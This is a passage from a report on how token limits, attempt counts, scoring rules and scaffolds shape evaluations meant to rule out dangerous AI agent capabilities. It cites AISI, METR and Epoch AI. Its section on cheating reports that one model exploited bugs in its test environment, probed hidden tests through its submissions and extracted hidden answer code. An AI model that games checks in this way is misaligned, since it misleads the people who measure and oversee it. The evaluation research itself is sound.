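where *y*(cap) is the score at the highest limit tested and *y*(cap/2) is the score at half that limit. Dividing by log₁₀ 2, about 0.301, converts the gain into points per tenfold increase in tokens. They count anything under 1 point as weak growth, and describe this as a convention for summarising the curves, not a statistical test.

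By this rule, every model was still improving at the limit on Terminal-Bench and the capture-the-flag tasks, as were three of the five models on The Last Ones. Every model's curve was flat on HealthBench. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. Results were mixed on the other two benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, for example, Opus 4.5 was still improving only without feedback, and Opus 4.6 only with it.

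A mixed result like this could easily be noise. With 100 tasks and five runs each, one success during the last doubling raises the score by 0.2 points and gives *g* = 0.66. Two successes give 1.33, so a single run can decide whether the curve counts as flat. On FrontierMath, one late success in 60 runs gives 5.5, so a curve counts as flat only if no run succeeded late. On The Last Ones, which gives credit for each of its 32 steps, one extra step in one of five runs gives 2.1.

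Suppose a model's true growth is 2 points per tenfold increase, twice the cut-off. 500 runs would then produce three late successes on average, but about 20% of the time the evaluator would see one or none by chance and wrongly call the curve flat. Even if 500 runs produce no late successes, the data are compatible with growth of up to 2 points per tenfold increase at 95% confidence. For the 60 FrontierMath runs, the upper bound is about 16 points. The true uncertainty is larger because these calculations treat all runs as independent, and five runs on the same task are not.

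Some models also need more runs than others. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares four sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3.5 on an open-ended packing puzzle, with 50 million tokens and five trials each. The spread in best score across trials was 0.184 for the 27-billion-parameter model and 0.024 for the 397-billion-parameter one, so five trials give a much less reliable estimate for the smaller model.

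An evaluator can make the rule less fragile by measuring growth over the last tenfold increase in the token limit instead of the last doubling. The same growth rate then produces over three times as many late successes to count. A curve that flattened only recently will still seem to be rising, but for a rule-out this is the safer mistake. The evaluator can also use its extra runs on tasks the agent solves late or never, since tasks it always solves early cannot add late successes.

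The rule can also mistake the bottom of the curve for a plateau, because a model that has not yet solved anything has a growth rate of zero. If AISI had scored The Last Ones as pass or fail and stopped at 20 million tokens, short of the 30 million that any successful run needed, it would have found *g* = 0 and an apparent plateau. Partial credit avoids this because the number of completed steps rises long before the agent finishes. McFadyen and colleagues also record the onset, the budget at which the success rate first exceeds 5%. A flat line before the onset is not evidence of a plateau.

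AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a different way to choose a limit, proposed by the security company Irregular. The evaluator calculates the cost per success at each budget and chooses the budget where it is lowest. The cost per success is high at very small budgets because few or no attempts succeed, and at very large ones because the evaluator keeps paying for agents that are stuck or have already made a fatal mistake.

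This is a sensible way to save money, but it can stop far too early to rule out a capability. AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% of the time at 50 million. At the lower limit, each success takes at most 40 million tokens. At the higher one, the failed runs alone use 117 million tokens per success if they all reach the limit. The lower limit therefore uses about a third as many tokens per success, but an evaluator who chose it would report a 5% success rate for a model that can reach 30%.

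### Why a limit cuts off the longest tasks first

AISI compared the time that people need for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it. The data covered 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's cyber tasks. The relationship is roughly a power law,

*N* = *c* *h*^α,

where *N* is the number of tokens, *h* is the human time, *c* is a constant and α is between about 0.7 and 1.0. Turning this around, the longest task that fits into a budget *B* is

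*h* = (*B*/*c*)^(1/α).

A token budget ten times larger allows for tasks 10 to 27 times longer. AISI argues that the work itself requires a minimum number of tokens, because the pattern holds even when counting only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task.

A fixed limit also becomes less adequate as models improve. In early 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% time horizon on its cyber tasks was doubling every 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. At that rate, the token limit would have to grow by a factor of roughly 3.5 to 6 each year to leave the same room for tasks at the edge of what models can do.

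The exponent is only a rough guide, and the work behind it is still unpublished. AISI's rule of thumb that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week-long task billions implies an exponent above 1. A 40-hour week is 40 times as long as an hour, so if the hour-long task takes 5 million tokens, the week-long one should take between 66 and 200 million. The true exponent may also be higher than AISI's estimate, because the data include only tasks that some agent solved within its limit and so leave out long tasks that need more tokens. For a week-long task, it seems wise to plan for anything from 100 million tokens to a few billion.

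Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates using more compute on the same task from using more because the task is larger. People also need more time for larger tasks. If a model uses 30 million tokens on a task that would take a person 20 hours, that does not by itself suggest that the model is using an unusual amount of compute to make up for a lack of skill.

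In The Last Ones, one such task, the agent starts inside a simulated company network and has to steal data from a protected database by finding its way around, stealing credentials and moving from one machine to the next. With up to 100 million tokens, a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI expects that performance would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models. This seems at odds with the plateau that McFadyen and colleagues found for Mythos Preview, but their finding is based on five runs, and one more step in one of them would have reversed it.

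### MirrorCode and budgets of a billion tokens

MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI built with METR, uses much larger budgets. The agent gets documentation, some example tests, and a program that it can run but whose source code it cannot read. It has to write its own version of the program, with output that exactly matches the original's. About a third of the tests are hidden from the agent, so it cannot pass by copying outputs into a lookup table.

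Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that agents in the original experiments could use 1 billion tokens per attempt on all but the largest programs, and that the leaderboard now allows 10 billion. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Many software benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 per task, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A $10 limit would have stopped the gotree run after 4% of its spending.

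Even the $251 run did not solve the task, because MirrorCode requires a program to pass every test and the best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes overall results in which 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run and another four had a run that scored above 99%. Lowering the pass mark to 99% would raise the count from 17 to 21 without any additional tokens. The models may also have seen the original programs in training, since they are open source. Epoch AI checked for memorisation and found that it did not seem to explain most of the results, but could not rule out that it helped.

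### How the limit changes the trend

A higher limit also makes progress between models look faster. In AISI's tests, raising the limit from 2.5 to 50 million tokens increased the best current models' 80% cyber horizon from about 2 hours to 14, and another recent model's from 40 minutes to 4 hours. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so the frontier trend among models from the past year is about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

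A 60% steeper trend would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 3 months, so the time horizon would grow 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold. This is only an illustration, because the 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period than the 60% estimate. Still, an evaluator who plans new tasks around the slower trend could find them saturated much sooner than expected.

The 14-hour estimate is less reliable than the 2-hour estimate because it is longer than any task in the suite. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. The estimate is best read as "about as long as the longest tasks, or longer".

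Factors other than tokens also limit these models. The budget grew by a factor of 20, but the horizons grew by only a factor of 6 or 7. If a lack of tokens were the only obstacle, the power law would predict a factor of at least 20. Some of the gap may come from the shortage of long tasks, and some from mistakes that a larger budget doesn't fix.

It is unclear how far the cyber results apply to other tasks. AISI notes that METR's findings suggest scores on some software tasks may stop rising at high budgets.

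### Smooth totals and steep tasks

On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so the capability curve is close to a straight line on a logarithmic token axis. Individual tasks behave quite differently, and the agent does not get slightly better at each of them with every doubling.

In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues examined individual tasks in two agent evaluations. For each task, the number of tokens an agent needs to succeed varies little on a logarithmic scale. The chance of success therefore follows a steep S-curve as the token budget grows, staying near zero below a certain budget and rising rapidly around it.

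A suite's success rate can rise smoothly with the token limit even when each task switches from failure to success within a narrow range. Suppose ten tasks typically need between 100,000 and 100 million tokens, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Each tenfold increase in the limit across that range then lets the agent solve about three more tasks, which raises the success rate by about 33 percentage points.

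The slope of the total score depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the model. If a suite has many one-hour tasks and many 20-hour tasks but few in between, its curve will rise, flatten and rise again. An evaluator who stops in the flat stretch will see a plateau caused by a gap in the task set rather than by the model's limit. Extending the straight line to larger token budgets is also risky, because the line continues only if the suite contains harder tasks that the model can eventually solve.

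The steepness also explains why several short runs can't replace one long run. If a task nearly always takes about 20 million tokens, ten runs of 2 million will all fail, while a single run of 20 million uses the same total and has a good chance of succeeding.

A few short runs can still be informative. Jorgensen and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to just 20 runs, each cut off at 1 million tokens, and could tell successive model generations apart. Those runs used at most 20 million tokens in total, compared with up to 27 billion for the full evaluation of 107 tasks with five runs each. But the researchers also found it hard to predict which new tasks a model would be able to complete, so a small test may show that a new model is better than the last one but can't identify which dangerous task it will be the first to complete.

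### Reach, reliability and efficiency

Two models can both score 50% when one solves the same half of the tasks on every attempt and the other has a 50% chance of solving any given task. The second model is the greater concern for a rule-out because it can solve every task in the suite.

McFadyen and colleagues therefore split progress into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how many output tokens a solution takes. The table gives their estimates of how each part changed from the oldest model to the newest on tasks of average difficulty, with their token coefficients converted into percentages.

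| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Output tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | No clear change |
| Capture-the-flag | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| Terminal-Bench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | No clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |

Newer models solve more tasks on every benchmark, and on most benchmarks they also solve them more consistently. They less reliably use fewer tokens for the same work, and the larger change is usually that they can do work their predecessors could not. According to AISI, however, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of individual tasks, depending on the suite.

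AISI now plots reach and reliability against the token budget, and is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether reach has stopped rising. This seems better than looking at the total score alone. If reach has levelled off and only reliability is still improving, extra tokens are no longer revealing new abilities. Requiring two successes screens out lucky runs, but when the aim is to rule out a dangerous capability, a single success is a reason to run the task more times.

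### False plateaus

A curve can also level off because something other than the token limit stops the agent, such as a cap on turns. If SWE-Bench Pro runs stop after 250 turns, they use about 16 million tokens, so raising the token limit to 30 million has no effect.

Time limits do the same. MirrorCode's original experiments had none, and one run on a large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The leaderboard now stops attempts after seven days, so it would cut off a run like that even if it had plenty of its 10 billion tokens left. Limits on single commands matter too. McFadyen and colleagues ended any command that ran for more than three minutes. This is fine for most of their tasks, but an agent that had to train a model for hours would fail at any token budget unless it could run the training in the background.

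Without context compaction, a run also ends when it fills the model's context window, the most text the model can take in at once. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, a 200,000-token window is full after 100 turns. By then the run has used about 10 million tokens in total, because the model processes the earlier context again on every turn, and the curve is flat from that point on.

Agents also stop early because they think they are done. To counter this, McFadyen and colleagues sent a message after each unsuccessful or unconfirmed submission that invited the agent to refine its answer or try a different approach. But many agents then kept submitting the same answer. After at least three submissions in a row with no other work in between, a small language model checked whether they all meant the same thing, and if so, the software ended the run. (On FrontierMath, the agent could do other work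 between submissions and still trigger the check.)

The researchers recorded why each run ended, which gives an upper bound on what a larger token limit could add. Only runs that reached the limit could have benefited from more tokens. With oracle feedback, these made up 13.2% of runs on Terminal-Bench, 5.0% on FrontierMath, 4.2% on Humanity's Last Exam and 0.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. Raising the limit on SWE-Bench Pro could therefore have added at most 0.3 points with everything else unchanged. This bound is stronger evidence than the growth rate *g* because it doesn't depend on how many late successes happened to occur.

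But the bound applies only to this protocol. Another 31% of the SWE-Bench Pro runs ended because the agent kept repeating itself, and a different scaffold might have helped some of them make progress. On HealthBench, 99.5% of runs with feedback ended this way. The curve is flat up to 10 million tokens, but almost no run used that many, so the experiment provides little evidence about what an agent could do if it kept working. To find out, an evaluator could restart a sample of the repetitive runs with a different prompt or scaffold and see whether any succeed.

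## How many attempts to allow and how to score them

An evaluator can give an agent more runs as well as more tokens per run. The same runs can produce a very low score or a very high one, depending on how the evaluator combines the results into one score.

| Score | What it measures | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | The average over all attempts | How well does the agent do on a typical attempt? |
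| pass@k | The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds | Can the agent do the task within *k* attempts, if someone can recognise a success? |
| pass^k | The chance that all *k* attempts succeed | Can people use the agent's work without checking it? |
| Best-of-k | The score of the attempt that a selector picks | How good a result does someone get from *k* attempts and this selector? |

A developer that can check every result can throw away the failures, so pass@k describes its situation well. When nobody checks the results, reliability matters more, because an agent that gets each step of a project right 90% of the time will get ten steps in a row right only 35% of the time.

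*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports several of these scores for 507 business-workflow tasks, with 20 runs per task. Kimi K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but its pass^20 was only 18%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 48%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth by mean score and second by pass^20. An evaluator trying to rule out a capability should worry most about Kimi K3, while a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised would do better with Opus 5.

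### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of runs

Suppose an agent succeeds in 2 of 10 runs, which puts pass@1 at 20%. There are 252 ways to choose 5 of the 10 runs, and 56 of those choices contain only failures. The estimate for pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or 78%. In general, with *c* successes in *n* runs,

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*.

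Putting the measured 20% into the formula for independent attempts gives 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, but this method underestimates pass@k on average. pass@k rises steeply at low success rates and flattens at high ones, so underestimating the success rate lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. The counting formula avoids this bias because its average over many repeated evaluations equals the true pass@k, according to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026).

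The matching estimate for pass^k, which *WRIT* (2026) uses, is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). With 2 successes in 10 runs, it puts pass^2 at 1/45, or 2%, whereas the shortcut of squaring the 20% success rate gives 4%. *One Success Isn't Reliability* uses the shortcut and reports a pass^20 of 11.75% for GPT-5.2, although the model succeeded in all 20 runs on only 44 of the 507 tasks, or 8.7%. The shortcut counts a task with 19 successes out of 20 as 36% of a task rather than 0.

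An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. If an agent fails all ten attempts, the formula gives zero for every *k* up to 10. But the true success rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, and at that rate the agent would almost certainly succeed at least once in 30 attempts. An evaluator would have to see about 130 failures in a row to show, with the same confidence, that an agent has less than an even chance of solving a task in 30 attempts.

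Few evaluators can run a task 130 times when each run takes days. Averaging over many tasks makes the suite's overall score more precise, but it doesn't make the estimate for a single dangerous task more precise. Partial credit does help in judging that task, because ten runs that all stall at the first step are more reassuring than ten that nearly finish.

### The effect on a whole suite

Extra attempts matter most for tasks that an agent rarely solves. For example, an agent might have a 90% chance of success on half the tasks in a suite and a 2% chance on the other half.

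| Attempts per task | Tasks with at least one success | Tasks with only successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 46% |
| 5 | 55% | 30% |
| 30 | 73% | 2% |
| 100 | 93% | almost 0% |

The agent solves less than half of the suite with one attempt per task. If it gets 30 attempts, it is almost certain to solve each easy task and solves 45% of the hard ones, which raises the total to about 73%. An evaluator using a 60% rule-out threshold would therefore reach opposite verdicts about the same model depending on the number of attempts.

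Evaluators can't predict from the mean score alone how much more attempts will raise it, so they need to keep the success rate for each task. If every task had a 46% chance of success per attempt, five attempts would be enough to solve 95% of them.

A fair comparison between models also requires the same number of attempts. Suppose two models are equally good at a task with a continuous score, and the evaluator compares the new model's best of 30 runs with the old model's best of 5. Each of the 35 runs is equally likely to be the best, so the new model has an 86% chance (30 in 35) of scoring higher.

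With continuous scores, the gain from taking the best of several runs depends on how much the runs vary. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 5 runs is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 30 is 2.0 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Thirty runs is realistic, since Anthropic has used the maximum over 30 trials for some of its tasks.

Usually only part of the spread in scores reflects real differences in quality. Suppose an agent's solutions differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 3 points, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 4. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of 5, because the variances add. The best of 30 solutions will score about 10 points above the average solution, but typically only about 4 points above it when measured again. One more measurement of the top-scoring solution is enough to remove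 the bias, and it takes little work compared with the 30 runs.

Research results may not follow a normal distribution. If one run in 30 finds a trick that the others miss, the best result can be far more than two standard deviations above the mean.

### Who picks the winner

pass@k assumes a perfect checker, which always recognises a correct attempt and never accepts a wrong one. Some agents have something close to that. Lean can check a proof, a clock can time a training run, and a thief knows whether the stolen password works. Unit tests are also good checkers if they exist before the agent starts, but a team that is fixing a new bug often has to write the test as well. For much of AI research there is no automatic check, for example on whether an experiment supports its conclusion or whether an idea deserves a month of compute.

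A reliable checker also saves money, because the agent can stop at its first success. In the suite above, an agent allowed 30 attempts per task would use only about 12 on average, since it rarely needs a second attempt at the easy tasks. METR notes in its survey that a fixed budget for every task differs from an average budget that the agent can divide among tasks as needed. Without a checker, the agent has to complete all 30 attempts before anyone can choose between them.

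*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, from precision, which is how well a selector finds the correct attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. Each attempt was a complete agent trajectory, checked with the repositories' unit tests.

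Without such a checker, most of the gain disappeared. On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. When the researchers had to pick one answer per problem, by majority vote or with a reward model (a model trained to score answers), the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Making more attempts doesn't help a majority vote select a correct answer that appears in only 1% of them.

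These models are far weaker than current ones, but Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, found a similar gap among agents such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They drew 496 tasks from seven existing benchmarks for search, coding, reasoning and tool use. Going from one attempt to four improved pass@k by roughly 50% on average. The researchers then had the agents choose among their own attempts by judging each one, comparing them in pairs, or taking a majority vote. All three methods scored below pass@k, and selection sometimes got worse as the number of attempts grew.

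The self-judging results are hard to interpret because they count how often a model approved correct attempts, so a model that approved everything would get a perfect score. The pairwise results are more informative because that method ends with one answer. Li and colleagues also tried GPT-5 as an outside judge, and it generally did worse than the models judging their own work. The researchers suspect that models can assess their own reasoning more easily.

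Even a small checker error rate can cause a large gap. Suppose a checker accepts every correct attempt but also 5% of wrong ones, and the agent submits the first attempt the checker accepts. On a task with a 2% success rate, wrong attempts that pass the check outnumber correct ones by more than two to one, so the chance of submitting a correct answer can never exceed 29%, no matter how many attempts are allowed. In the example suite, the score with 30 attempts would fall from 73% to about 63%.

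Selection may be getting better. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025) reports the best results from list-wise methods, in which the selector compares all the candidates together. McFadyen and colleagues mention a small pilot in which a language-model selector recovered much of the lost performance on some benchmarks. But selectors still often have little information for choosing between candidates. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) examines a verifier's scores on 36 Terminal-Bench tasks that had both successful and failed runs. The median gap between scores was 0.049, and the gap was below 0.02 on 14 of the tasks.

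A developer can also pay people to choose among the results. At $150 an hour, reviewing 30 results for half an hour each would cost $2,250. If each run cost $105, as Claude Fable 5.2's did on OWE-Bench, the review would add about 70% to the cost of the runs. That is affordable for an important problem, though human reviewers will also make mistakes.

To rule out a capability, the evaluator can avoid much of this uncertainty by reporting pass@k as an upper bound. If pass@k is below the threshold, no selector could have reached the threshold with the same attempts. If pass@k is above the threshold but the mean score is below it, the verdict depends on how well the developer could identify the successful attempts.

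### Resubmitting within a run

An agent can also make several attempts within one trajectory and learn from the earlier ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the share of tasks agents solved on their first submission with the share they solved on any submission. Resubmission added between 6 percentage points (on FrontierMath) and 17 (on Humanity's Last Exam), averaged over runs with and without feedback.

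| Benchmark | Gain without feedback (points) | Gain with oracle feedback (points) | Submissions needed for 90% of the gain (without / with feedback) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 / 3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 / 5 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 / 3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 / 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 / 13 |

Oracle feedback had by far its largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission raised the success rate from about 24% to 33% without feedback and to 50% with it. SWE-Bench Pro was the only other benchmark where feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success.

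The agents had no tools for the exam, and many of their submissions were short guesses. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions so that agents couldn't go through the options, but being told that an answer is wrong still narrows the search. Nobody can give an agent that information on an open research question, so the 33% is a better guide than the 50% for tasks with no outside check. Oracle feedback is more realistic for a programming task with a good test suite, because the agent would have something close to it in practice.

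Even the 33% is generous. In the runs without feedback, the agent didn't know which of its submissions was right, but the evaluator did and gave credit for any correct one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission instead, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro there was no drop, because models kept their correct answers. (This must refer to the last submission, since first submissions there scored 12.7 points lower.)

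Li and colleagues saw agents lose correct answers too. They made each agent continue until it had used a set amount of context, and agents failed some tasks with a larger budget that they had solved with a small one. Part of this is chance, because the agent started afresh for each budget. Still, prompting an agent to keep going can lower its score if only the final answer counts. Evaluators should count only the last submission if they want to know what a user would receive, and every submission if they want to rule out a capability.

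Newer models gain less from resubmission on Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench, probably because they solve more tasks on the first try. Allowing only one submission may therefore exaggerate the progress from an old model to a new one on those benchmarks.

### One long run or several short ones

With a fixed total budget, allowing more runs makes each one shorter. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) treats the number of runs and their length as separate dimensions. It measures the chance of at least one success in *k* runs of at most *T* rounds each, where a round is one action and its result. If a task requires the agent to read the result of one experiment before choosing the next, no number of one-round attempts can replace a longer run.

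McFadyen and colleagues estimated the trade-off from their existing trajectories. For each benchmark, they compared one run with the full token budget to ten runs with a tenth of the budget each, and counted the ten as a success if at least one succeeded.

| Benchmark | Total tokens | One long run | Ten short runs | Total at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10M | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
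| Humanity's Last Exam | 5M | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | 10M | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10M |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30M | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30M |
| FrontierMath | 10M | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10M |

Ten short runs did better than one long run on all five benchmarks at the full budget, but most of the advantage was on the two question-answering benchmarks, where an attempt needs few tokens. The HealthBench figures count any answer with an above-median score as a success. On the other three benchmarks, splitting the budget helped only near the top of the tested range. With 5 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro, one long run would have been better.

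The comparison probably makes short runs look better than they are, because many long runs ended in repetition before using their whole budget, and ten fresh starts used some of the tokens those runs left over.

The advantage of short runs also shrinks with newer models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, and Opus 4.6 did worse on Terminal-Bench too. RE-Bench's earlier finding that agents benefit from splitting their time into short runs may therefore not hold for current models.

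This suggests that an evaluator with a large reference budget should first make each run long enough for the curve to flatten, and only then pay for more runs. If a developer would spend $10,000 on a problem and the curve flattens at $1,000, the evaluator can test ten full-length attempts. If the curve is still rising at $10,000, each run should get the full $10,000. The evaluator will still need to repeat the run, but should use the repeats only to estimate how often one $10,000 attempt succeeds, unless the developer would pay for several attempts.

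### Successes from cheating

An agent can also pass the check without doing the task. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon suite and detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had run with its ReAct scaffold. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

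METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though all three use the same model, token budget and runs. By comparison, raising AISI's token limit 20-fold lengthened the horizons on its cyber tasks by a factor of 6 or 7. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, but based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

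Each rule has its own bias. Counting cheating as failure can understate what the model is capable of, because it may never have tried to do the task honestly. That is the more dangerous error when the goal is to rule out a capability. Counting cheating as success treats skill at finding leaks as skill at the task. Discarding the runs makes a model look better than it is if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. In Sol's case, discarding also left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

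METR believes that the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of the tasks can influence the cheating rate. Stating more clearly what is forbidden might therefore change a model's measured horizon without changing its abilities.

More attempts give an agent more chances to cheat. Suppose an agent cannot solve a task honestly but finds an exploit in 2% of its attempts. Over 30 attempts, it has a 45% chance of passing at least once. If reviewers catch nine in ten of these passes, there is still a 6% chance that at least one goes undetected, and a suite with 50 such tasks would produce about three false successes.

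A mistake in the scoring can have the same effect. In the grade-school maths set that Brown and colleagues used, the answer key was wrong for one problem. Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave the wrong answer listed in the key in 10,000 attempts, but the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct did and received credit for it. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same solution, so a faulty program could pass on a lucky run. The researchers got similar results after removing those problems, which suggests that luck did not cause most of the rise from 15.9% to 56%.

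On tasks with a continuous score, taking the maximum makes the problem worse. If 29 runs speed up a program by a few percent and one breaks the timer and records a tenfold speedup, the best-of-30 score is that false speedup. The evaluator has to inspect the runs, starting with the highest scores, before picking the best one.

Extra attempts can also help, because they produce more honest runs. If a model cheats on 80% of its attempts at a task, the chance of getting no honest run is 26% with six attempts and about 0.1% with 30. But the honest runs may differ from the rest, for instance if the model looks for an exploit only after its first idea fails. It is better to close the exploit and run the task again. If the model then solves the task, it has the ability. If it keeps failing, its earlier passes probably depended on the exploit.

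## Which scaffold to use and how much it matters

A model's score can change with the scaffold even if the tasks, the token limit and the number of attempts stay the same.

### The main designs

ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts and then reads the result. To fix a bug, the model might run the tests, read the error message, edit a line and run the tests again.

In METR's Triframe scaffold, an advisor suggests a strategy before each action, several actors draft possible actions in parallel, and several raters compare the drafts. The same model plays all these roles, and the scaffold carries out only the highest-rated action. This can catch a bad action before it does damage, but it uses more tokens. With one advisor, three actors and two raters, for example, the model might have to read the history six times for a single action.

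Codex and Claude Code are the coding agents that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code is also a loop, but the main agent can start subagents that search through code or plan the next steps. Both have much longer prompts than METR's scaffolds, including instructions to keep a to-do list. Each company has tuned its scaffold for its own models.

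Other scaffolds target a single benchmark or kind of task. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, had Claude Opus 4.8 adapt a scaffold to research-engineering tasks. The adapted scaffold tells the agent to work out what the scoring program rewards, to try a larger change when the score stops rising, and to restore the best version of its work before it finishes. Such scaffolds can make a large difference. Anthropic used an experimental scaffold when it recorded a 427-fold kernel speed-up for Claude Opus 4.6.

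The name of a design doesn't fully specify a scaffold. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and describes them as mixtures of common loop elements rather than distinct types. Two ReAct scaffolds may differ in their prompts, tools and handling of old messages.

### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

Some people doubt METR's time horizons because they expect models to do much better in the scaffolds that developers have built for them. METR tested this in February 2026 by running Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and GPT-5 with Codex on the same suite where it had already measured Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. Each model had the same token limit in both of its scaffolds, 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. METR also added messages that told the agent how many tokens it had left, and made the software retry requests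 that timed out.

To check whether the differences could be due to chance, METR resampled the results at random many times and recalculated the time horizons each time (bootstrapping). Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is close to an even split. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favours Triframe but is not statistically significant.

A figure near 50% can mean either that two scaffolds are almost equally good or that the data are too noisy to tell them apart, so these percentages don't show how large the difference could be. METR concludes only that the choice doesn't make a huge difference for these two models.

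METR repeated its measurement of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with 32 million tokens because the capability curve had not clearly levelled off by 8 million. The preliminary time horizon barely changed. METR reports no such rerun for Codex.

Some of the failures seem to occur because people normally use these products interactively. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by reporting to a nonexistent user and offering to do more work. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway. On a task with a limited number of queries, it used most of them in a script that didn't print the answers.

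METR cautions that its versions of Codex and Claude Code are still rough, and that prompts discouraging agents from giving up early might make them moderately better. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for coding, might also do better in Codex than GPT-5 does, though METR doubts that its time horizon would more than double. A doubling would equal several months of progress at recent rates. METR also set a fairly high bar by comparing each commercial scaffold with whichever of its own two scaffolds seems to work better for the model being tested. Preliminary data suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct than with Triframe, while GPT-5 does better with Triframe.

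A commercial scaffold can even do much worse than an evaluator's own. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's scaffold and less than an hour with Codex. METR could not run both scaffolds on exactly the same tasks, but a difference of at least 2.7 times is hard to explain by that alone. A simple scaffold with automatic compaction also did worse, although METR had put much less work into it.

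### Controlled studies from 2026

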